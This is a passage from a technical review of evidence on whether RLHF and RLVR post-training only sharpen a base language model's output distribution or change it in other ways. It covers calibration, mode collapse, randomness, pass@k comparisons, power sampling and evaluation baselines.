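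A lower temperature does not explain another result in the same paper. Bai and colleagues tested a 52-billion-parameter programming model on HumanEval before and after RLHF, trying ten combinations of temperature and top-p and keeping the best score for each number of attempts. The RLHF version scored higher at every number of attempts from 1 to 100. If RLHF had only lowered the effective temperature, the original model should have matched it at one of the lower settings.

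### Repairing calibration

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran what they call a quick experiment on a model trained with the same RLHF method. They gave it multiple-choice questions with lettered options and treated the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The RLHF model was badly calibrated, although their large base models were well calibrated on such questions. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on three sets of questions. With two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%.

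If RLHF had only sharpened a well-calibrated base model, the temperature that restores calibration would also recover the base model. Restoring calibration at T = 2.5 would then mean that the RLHF model behaves like the base model at T = 0.4, but the gender-bias scores matched at about T = 0.6. This discrepancy is only weak evidence against pure sharpening, because the two experiments used models with different amounts of pretraining and Bai and colleagues compared theirs with context-distilled models. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

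Newer models show the same basic pattern. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A temperature that corrects the model's confidence in one case would be wrong for the other.

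Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used base models to recalibrate their post-trained versions without knowing the correct answers. Their method finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. At first this made the post-trained models underconfident, because the two models sometimes preferred different answers. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the post-trained model gives it 0.9. Raising the temperature can bring 0.9 down towards 0.5 but never below it, so the best fit for that question is an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues solved this by fitting the temperature only to questions on which both models preferred the same answer.

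On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, the method cut the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. (Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence.) Fitting the temperature to the correct answers instead left an error of 9.7%, probably because each subject had few labelled questions. Luo and colleagues also used medical exam questions to test versions of Llama-3.1-8B from successive stages of post-training.

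| Post-training | Error at T = 1 | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% |

Almost all the miscalibration added after SFT came from DPO, and a temperature change removed most of the calibration error at every stage. A temperature change is therefore a good way to correct overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, but this does not show that post-training only sharpened these models, because two models can both be well calibrated while preferring different answers. Luo and colleagues also had to discard questions on which the first choice had changed, and sharpening alone would not have changed it. On MMLU they fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so those results do not show that one temperature would work for all subjects.

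Other recent methods use the base model in more complicated ways. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small component to convert the post-trained model's internal states into approximations of the base model's, then read the confidence from those. This reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best earlier methods that did not require known correct answers. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured base models' confidence in the answers of five post-trained Qwen3 models and found that, for all five, it was a worse confidence measure than how often the post-trained model repeated the same answer across samples.

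Confidence that a model states as a number can be even harder to repair. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for correcting an RLVR model's stated confidence on medical questions was about 47.9, which turns a stated 90% into 51%. The corrected numbers are less misleading, but nearly all of them fall between 50% and 62%. Temperature also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, and deciding which questions the model should decline to answer depends on that order.

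### The mode-collapse dispute

In November 2022, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, written under the pseudonym janus, started an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether RLHF causes "mode collapse", a strong tendency to produce the same few outputs. The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which janus believed OpenAI had trained with RLHF. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number.

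Some readers suggested that text-davinci-002's low-entropy output was just the result of a lower effective temperature. To check, janus asked the model whether bugs are real and raised the temperature. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed. At 1.9 they quickly turned into nonsense, but before that they still said, as usual, that the question has no single answer.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to its most likely token, a total of 0.0009 to ten sensible alternatives, and the remaining 0.0001 to 50,000 nonsensical tokens.

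| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 95.8% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41.8% | 3.1% | 55.1% |

The sensible alternatives never get more than a few percent of the probability, because the many nonsensical tokens take up most of what the most likely token loses. Sharpening a competent base model could not have produced this distribution, since undoing the sharpening would give back the base model, which rarely writes nonsense.

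The post also described "attractors". When janus changed a sentence in the middle of a reply and let the model continue at temperature zero, the reply often returned to almost the same ending. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

The claim about RLHF was wrong. In a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a different method that used the same human feedback data. The observations about the model stood, but they were no longer evidence about RLHF. Commenters later pointed out that text-davinci-002 was based on code-davinci-002, not davinci. The post had reported that davinci's and text-davinci-002's preferences among the integers seemed uncorrelated, which would rule out pure sharpening, but this difference could have existed before post-training.

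A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 had disappeared. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the post-trained ones. The post suggests that RLHF may cause less collapse than supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, the method used for text-davinci-002, because RLHF penalizes moving away from the starting model. But the test used only four prompts, and the entropies were uncertain because OpenAI's service reported only some of the token probabilities. The author later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did show lower entropy after RLHF.

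A commenter objected that next-token entropy could miss the problem. OpenAI researchers had once trained a model to write text with positive sentiment, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties. Such a model might choose among many possible words at every point, giving it normal token entropy, and still end every story at a wedding. The commenter suggested comparing the meanings of whole samples instead. The post's author had tried this with text embeddings but gave up because the embeddings of similar replies were far apart.

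### Random numbers and games with open models

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) avoided the uncertainty about training methods by using open models. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. Measured by chi-squared, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even distribution than the base models'. Most post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but only slightly more than other numbers, so this result by itself looks like sharpening.

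West and Potts then tried to equalize entropy. They sampled the 8-billion-parameter models at temperatures of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. For each post-trained model, they used the lowest temperature at which its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The post-trained models still generated numbers less evenly than the base model did. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers, as in the example with nonsensical tokens.

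This is good evidence against pure sharpening. If post-training had only sharpened the model, the matching temperature would have restored the base model's distribution over all tokens, valid and invalid, and a higher temperature would have made the distribution over the numbers more even than the base model's. However, the base and post-trained models received differently formatted prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Matching entropy over the eleven valid integers alone would not have been a useful test. A distribution's distance from an even one depends almost entirely on its entropy, so all the models would have looked about equally random regardless of their training.

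*B-score* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o also favours 7, choosing it as its random digit about 40% of the time even at T = 1.5. Without the base model's answers, we cannot tell whether post-training created this preference or sharpened an existing one.

When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one reply, the post-trained models used the numbers more evenly than the base models did, but avoided repeating them. Ten independent draws from eleven integers contain 3.2 repeats on average, and only about 0.15% contain none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained model most often produced none. Strengthening a preference for 7 would have caused more repeats. Sharpening could explain the pattern only if the base model was already slightly less likely to repeat numbers it had just used.

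The models also played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors, and a version of hide-and-seek, against a program that could see their probabilities. The program always played the best reply to the model's most likely move, so the only defence was to be unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
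| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| 8B base | −22 | 34 |
| 8B post-trained | −25 to −40 | −13 to −55 |
| 70B base | −15 | 51 |
| 70B post-trained | −21 to −50 | 6 to −38 |

The base models were the hardest to exploit at both sizes. But all the models played at T = 1, and a sharpened copy of a base model would also have lost more often, so we can't tell from the scores whether post-training did more than sharpen the distribution. Changes in predictability during play are more informative. In rock paper scissors, post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but base models did not consistently do so. If the degree of sharpening depends on the result of the previous round, no single temperature will undo it.

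### Repetition across samples

Assessing the objection about wedding parties requires a measure that compares samples with each other, because even the entropy of complete replies is not always enough. An entropy of H bits per token is equivalent to choosing among 2^H equally likely tokens, and 2^H is called the branching factor. Suppose one model writes ten-token replies and always chooses between two equally likely tokens, so its branching factor is 2. Another model begins every reply with the same five tokens, then chooses among four equally likely tokens at each of the other five positions. Both models have 10 bits of entropy per reply and an average of 1 bit per token, although only the second model repeats the same opening.

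Both models average 1 bit per token, and both can write 1,024 equally likely replies. One model has a fixed opening, so all its replies start with the same five tokens. Two replies from the other model share their first five tokens only 3% of the time. Changing the temperature affects neither model, because all the available choices are equally likely.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found a similar pattern in real models. They collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts from Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. To make the replies about equally diverse by number of distinct word sequences, they used top-p = 0.9 for the RLHF models and a narrower 0.7 for the base models. The RLHF models still repeated far more long passages across replies. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's replies to a prompt, almost twice the share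 for the base model. A run of 25 tokens, about a sentence, appeared in a quarter of the RLHF replies.

Li and colleagues then lined up the replies with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, and looked for passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in at least 20% of the replies. The RLHF replies contained several of these "anchor spans", usually in the same order and with more varied text between them. In the examples they show, the base model's replies had none. Li and colleagues suggest that the spans act as an outline that keeps a long reply coherent. The test shows that two sets of replies can be equally diverse overall but differ greatly in how much they repeat. It is limited as evidence about temperature, because Li and colleagues narrowed the base model's sampling with top-p and did not raise the RLHF model's temperature.

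Their measurements of token probabilities are harder to explain with a single temperature change. When continuing its own text, the RLHF model gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base model's average was well below 0.7. On text written by people, however, the RLHF model gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base model did. Lowering a base model's temperature would reduce the number of such tokens on any text.

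Li and colleagues also used the Shannon Game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the correct next one. Temperature cannot affect the result because it never changes the ranking. The RLHF model did worse than the base model on story passages, so it had lost some of the base model's information about which tokens were likely, in addition to having a narrower output distribution.

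### The log-odds test

Comparing individual log-odds can settle whether a model has only been sharpened, while comparing averages cannot. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". If post-training acted exactly like a temperature T, a plot of the new log-odds against the old would be a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1/T. The table shows why this test is stricter than matching entropy. It gives invented probabilities of "yes" for a base model, a sharpened copy with a slope of 2.5, and a third model that has the same entropy as the sharpened copy on every question.

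| Question | Base model | Sharpened copy | Third model | Third model at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

At T = 2.5, the sharpened copy and the third model both have exactly the base model's entropy, but only the sharpened copy has recovered the base model's answers. On the plot, three of the third model's points lie on the line, while the point for question 3 is far below it and has the wrong sign.

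The gender-bias plot by Bai and colleagues comes close to this test. If RLHF had acted like a temperature of 0.6, the plot's 76 points would lie near a line with a slope of about 1.7. The paper reports a very strong correlation but no slope, and the correlation could be strong even if some occupations shifted much more than others.

A full test would use an open model with checkpoints from each stage of training. The evaluator would give every checkpoint the same prompts in the same format and read the probabilities directly. Estimates from samples are unreliable when a probability is near 0 or 1, since a model that answers "yes" in all 100 samples appears to have infinite log-odds. The questions should come from several tasks, and the prompts should include both human-written text and the models' own replies, because Li and colleagues found that the changes differed between the two.

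Post-training might sharpen the probabilities of whole replies, which, unlike an ordinary temperature change, can alter how the possible next tokens rank by probability. To check for this, an evaluator would have both models compute the probabilities of the same complete replies, some written by each model. The evaluator would then take pairs of replies to the same prompt, compute the log-ratios of their probabilities under each model, and plot one model's log-ratios against the other's. If this plot is a straight line but the next-token plot is not, the base model could be recovered in principle, but not with the temperature setting. Power sampling, which the next section discusses, approximates this kind of sharpening.

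If the points for every task and kind of text lay close to one line, a single temperature would undo post-training. If each task had its own line with a different slope, an evaluator could still match the models, but would need a different temperature for each task. If the points were scattered widely around the line, or many changed sign on questions where the base model had a clear preference, no temperature could recover the base model. Existing evidence makes a single line unlikely, because post-training changed some models' first choices and sharpened their probabilities more in some contexts than in others.

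## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or concentrates what was there

Models solve far more mathematics and programming problems on the first attempt after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or shifts probability towards solutions they already produced occasionally. Lowering the sampling temperature can also cause such a shift, so evaluators need to control for output entropy before they credit RLVR with new abilities.

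### Base models catch up over many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Both versions received the same prompt and ran at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p = 0.95. The RLVR models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them at pass@k as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps models find solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they can solve.

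Sharpening alone can cause such a crossing, but the crossing is also less regular than this summary suggests. In a more controlled experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RLVR algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, the set of 500 competition problems used in several experiments above. One of the algorithms, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several replies to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

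| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |

After 150 steps, GRPO was slightly behind the base model at k = 256 on one test and slightly ahead on the other. Reinforce++, another of the six algorithms, beat the base model on both. By step 450, GRPO had clearly declined at k = 256, losing 5.2 points on Omni-MATH, or about 43 problems, while its pass@1 was still rising.

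Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already produce the RLVR model's reasoning. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. For two of the problems, they measured the perplexity of the RLVR model's replies under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln p per token, so it is low when the base model gives the reply's tokens high probability. The RLVR model's replies had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's more typical replies.

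Perplexity is weak evidence here because it averages over tokens. Suppose the base model gives 960 tokens of a 1,000-token reply a probability of 0.9 each and the other 40 a probability of 0.05 each. The perplexity is 1.25, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.8. But the base model would make all 40 unlikely choices only about once in 10^52 attempts.

### The matched-entropy control

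Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explained the narrowing by raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output entropy roughly matched that of the base Qwen2.5-7B sampled at T = 0.6. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the RLVR model's entropy rose from 0.22 at T = 0.6 to 0.47 at T = 0.9, close to the base model's level. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. They conclude that reduced entropy contributes to the narrowing but does not fully explain it.

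This is good evidence against the simplest form of sharpening, in which RLVR acts like a temperature of 0.67 on every next-token distribution. If it did, sampling the RLVR model at T = 0.9 would be the same as sampling the base model at T = 0.6, because 0.67 × 0.9 ≈ 0.6, and the two pass@k curves would have coincided apart from sampling error.

The control matched token entropy but does not rule out other kinds of concentration. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that RLVR can lower answer entropy even when token entropy rises, so the RLVR model at T = 0.9 may still have produced fewer different final answers than the base model. The control also used one pair of models and did not cover the 450-step run, which had the clearest loss.

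A second experiment suggests that raising the temperature does not restore the lost range. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The trained model led the base model by 9.5 points at pass@1, but at pass@256 it scored 61.4% and the base model 61.6%, both at T = 0.6. The trained model's pass@256 fell to 59.1% at T = 0.8 and 58.3% at T = 0.4.

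### Spreading attempts over several temperatures

Temperature can also change which model solves more problems. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one sample at temperature 0. They counted a problem as solved if any sample at any temperature solved it.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, T = 0.6 | Qwen3-8B, T = 0.6 | Qwen3-4B, all temperatures | Qwen3-8B, all temperatures |
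|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 97.8% |

On MATH-500, the larger model scored higher at T = 0.6, but the smaller one scored higher when samples from all temperatures were pooled. Pooling uses about 12 times as many samples, so to check the effect of sample count alone, the researchers drew 13,312 samples per AIME 2025 problem from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature, 0.7. GPT-5 judged that the samples after the first 1,024 added only correct answers with invalid reasoning. Spreading the samples over several temperatures instead solved two more of the 30 problems.

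Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. In their example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. But even if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 samples would contain no successes about 14% of the time. Another reason for caution is that Orly and colleagues found that most of the benefit of mixed temperatures disappears after tuning a single temperature to k.

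They also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version with further reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never caught up with Polaris, however many samples they drew. When they pooled samples over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it solved 27 of the 30 problems, as many as Polaris did at T = 1.4. Pooling might have helped Polaris too. Although the paper calls Qwen3-4B the base model, it had already gone through post-training. The comparison therefore tests what more reinforcement learning adds to a post-trained model, and does not contradict the crossing that Yue and colleagues found with true base models.

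### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can reward guessing when k is large. A model that never reasons correctly but guesses the right answer once in 500 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 1,024. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. If 4 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only one of those also has correct reasoning, pass@256 is 68% and CoT-Pass@256 is 25%.

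Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the RLVR model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024. The lead was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that MATH-500 and AMC23 are too easy, or that the base model saw their problems in pretraining. AIME 2025 appeared after the base model's training data ended.

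The new measure relies on an eight-billion-parameter language model, which graded each piece of reasoning several times. Wen and colleagues call this reliance a key limitation in the paper's 2025 version, though they also checked difficult cases by hand. Their standard requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps might fail even if it could solve the problem by sound reasoning.

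Yue and colleagues had also checked by hand whether models were guessing on GSM8K school mathematics problems that they solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model gave at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RLVR model did so for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME 2024 problems, the base model gave valid reasoning for five of six and the RLVR model for four of six. These samples are small and come from a smaller model, but they show that the base model did not solve hard problems only by luck.

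Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where code has to pass tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RLVR model, beat its starting model for k up to 1,024 on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Yue and colleagues found the opposite with other pairs of programming models. So lucky guesses cannot explain the whole disagreement, and the training recipe probably matters.

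Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of replies with correct reasoning, and let a and b be the chances that correct and incorrect reasoning lead to the right answer. GRPO gives each reply an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. In a large group of replies, the average advantages are

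correct reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the advantages are 1.46 and −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning even though it checks only answers. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer more often, training favours the flawed reasoning instead. This explains how correct reasoning that the model already samples can become more common, which is compatible with either side of the dispute.

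### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RLVR only sharpens the distribution over whole replies, sampling from a sharpened base model should reproduce its gains without training. Karan and Du tested this with power sampling, the rewriting method described earlier, using an exponent of 4. Each rewrite starts at a random position in the reply. The method always accepts a rewrite that is more probable than the current reply, and accepts one that is half as probable with a chance of (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. These figures ignore a correction for how likely the program was to propose each version.

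| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, while a low temperature alone recovered 67% for one model and 54% for the other. Power sampling did better than GRPO on the programming test HumanEval, but the GRPO training had covered only mathematics. The comparison with Phi is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

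Power sampling did not reproduce GRPO's loss of variety. On MATH-500, it beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. GRPO's replies were also more concentrated among those to which the base model assigned the highest probability. GRPO may have sharpened the distribution more than power sampling did, or changed it in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with other models and harder problems. They limited every method to 8,192 tokens per reply and sampled the base models at T = 0.6.

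| Test and base model | Greedy decoding | T = 0.6 | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
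| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain on MATH-500 and had no consistent benefit on AIME. The choice of baseline explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's result. With sampling at T = 0.25 as the baseline instead of ordinary sampling, Karan and Du's power sampling recovered 61% and 70% of the remaining gain for the two Qwen models. Those figures are still far higher, so differences between the models or their training must also matter.

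The AIME result is weaker evidence against sharpening itself because the sampler may not have worked well on long replies. Under power sampling, the share of replies without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The AIME runs and Karan and Du's runs both used 16 blocks and 10 rewriting steps per block. If the blocks divide the token limit evenly, each block had 512 tokens in the AIME runs and 192 in Karan and Du's. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more steps.

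In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the sampler wastes computation by choosing positions uniformly, because whole-reply sharpening changes the base model mainly at a few high-entropy decision points. However, Zhang and colleagues also tried rewriting only at positions where a classifier predicted the base and RLVR models would differ most, and the Qwen3-4B base model still scored 9.8% on all 120 AIME problems. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses a much faster sampler for the same target distribution. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons, but none used AIME.

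### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then tested how many of the RLVR model's token choices the base model needs to match its score. They sampled from the base model except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and there they used the RLVR model's token. The RLVR model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the base model's AIME score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RLVR model. This recovers 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%.

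| Method on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 14.7% |
| The same, with the RLVR model's top token at those positions | 18.4% |
| RLVR model | 19.3% |

The third row is a direct test of sharpening, because always taking the base model's top token is the most extreme sharpening possible at that position. This added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word, whereas the RLVR model's choices added 5.2. Lowering the temperature could not have produced the RLVR model's choices, because it keeps the tokens in the same order of probability. Sharpening the distribution over whole replies could, in principle, have produced them.

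One example suggests that the borrowed tokens prompt checks that the base model can carry out but does not start on its own. The task in an AIME 2025 problem is to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families of 51 and 67 pairs, which share one pair, so the answer is 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts. In one combined reply, the RLVR model supplied the word "Wait" after the total of 118, and the base model then wrote most of the check for overlap and reached 117.

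The timing of words such as "Wait" matters more than their frequency. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule lowered its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. In successful combined replies to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words.

The combined method also kept more variety than the RLVR model, solving 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. That was 6.1 points more than the RLVR model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points more than the base model, though the interval for the second difference includes zero. The method runs both models at every token, so equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal computation. The result shows that a model can gain most of RLVR's accuracy without the full loss of diversity, but not that RLVR created solutions the base model could never reach.

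### Training without correct answers

Some experiments train models without any information about correct answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* trains a model only to lower its own token entropy. Ten training steps on one problem, without its answer, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500. The gain must therefore come from concentrating abilities the model already had, or from side effects such as better formatting.

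Applying the method to an RLVR model lowered its entropy but also reduced its average accuracy from 44.1% to 39.1%. The weaker base model Llama-3.1-8B improved by less than a percentage point.

The paper also suggests why higher sampling temperatures hurt these models but often help RLVR models. Entropy minimization strengthens tokens that are already probable, so it suits greedy decoding. RLVR instead promotes some previously unlikely tokens to middle ranks, and the model needs a higher temperature to select them. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but the opposite responses to temperature are further evidence that the two kinds of training have different effects.

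Reinforcement learning can also sharpen a model when the reward contains no useful information. In a research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO increased the probability of whichever action was already more likely under the starting model, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. A gain after training on random rewards may therefore come from a bias in the algorithm that makes already likely outputs more likely.

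### Underreported baselines

The reported gain from reinforcement learning depends on how accurately the model was evaluated before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including work that used random rewards, a single training example, or the model's own confidence as the reward. In most of them, the starting models scored well below the results in Qwen's official releases or in standardized evaluations. One paper reported about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) had measured 64.3%. In several cases, the published score after training was lower than the official or standardized score for the starting model.

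The same problem affects experiments described above. The table shows how much Karan and Du's GRPO score of 78.5% improves on different baselines for the same model and test.

| Score before reinforcement learning | Baseline | Apparent gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 28.9 |
| *One-shot Entropy Minimization* | 53.0% | 25.5 |
| *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* | 64.3% | 14.2 |
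| Karan and Du, T = 0.25 | 69.0% | 9.5 |

The two middle rows combine scores from different test set-ups. Chandak and colleagues had to do the same because they knew of no released weights for the trained models. A better set-up might have raised the scores after training too, so their review shows that the true gains are unknown, not that they are zero.

#### Prompts and answer formats

Baselines also differ for reasons other than temperature. For the base Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Karan and Du report 49.8% with ordinary sampling, whereas Yue and colleagues report 34.5% at T = 0.6. Lowering the temperature raised this model's score in Karan and Du's experiment, so the temperature difference alone should have made Yue and colleagues' score the higher one. The prompt, the required answer format or the grading probably caused the gap. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no worked examples,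 and note that it often produced unformatted or nonsensical replies.

RLVR can improve formatting as well as reasoning. In the GRPO training run by Zhang and colleagues, the share of replies with no valid final answer fell from 41% early in training to 3% by the end.

RLVR can appear to help only on the first attempt when it teaches a model the answer format. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its replies, and the grader can read the answer in only 60% of them, whether or not the solution is right. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. Training that fixes only the format raises pass@1 to 50% and leaves pass@16 almost unchanged.

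*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) identifies other confounds, including unequal computing budgets and test problems that appeared in the training data. It also warns that a model may confidently answer questions after training that it previously declined, which changes its score without improving its reasoning.

#### Random variation

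Scores on small tests also vary from run to run. On a 30-problem AIME exam, one problem is worth 3.3 points. In repeated evaluations by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's pass@1 on all 120 AIME problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, and the RLVR model's score on AIME 2025 ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%. Scores vary much more between training runs. With identical settings, average scores after entropy minimization differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds, and the paper reports peak scores.

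### Claims that survive the controls

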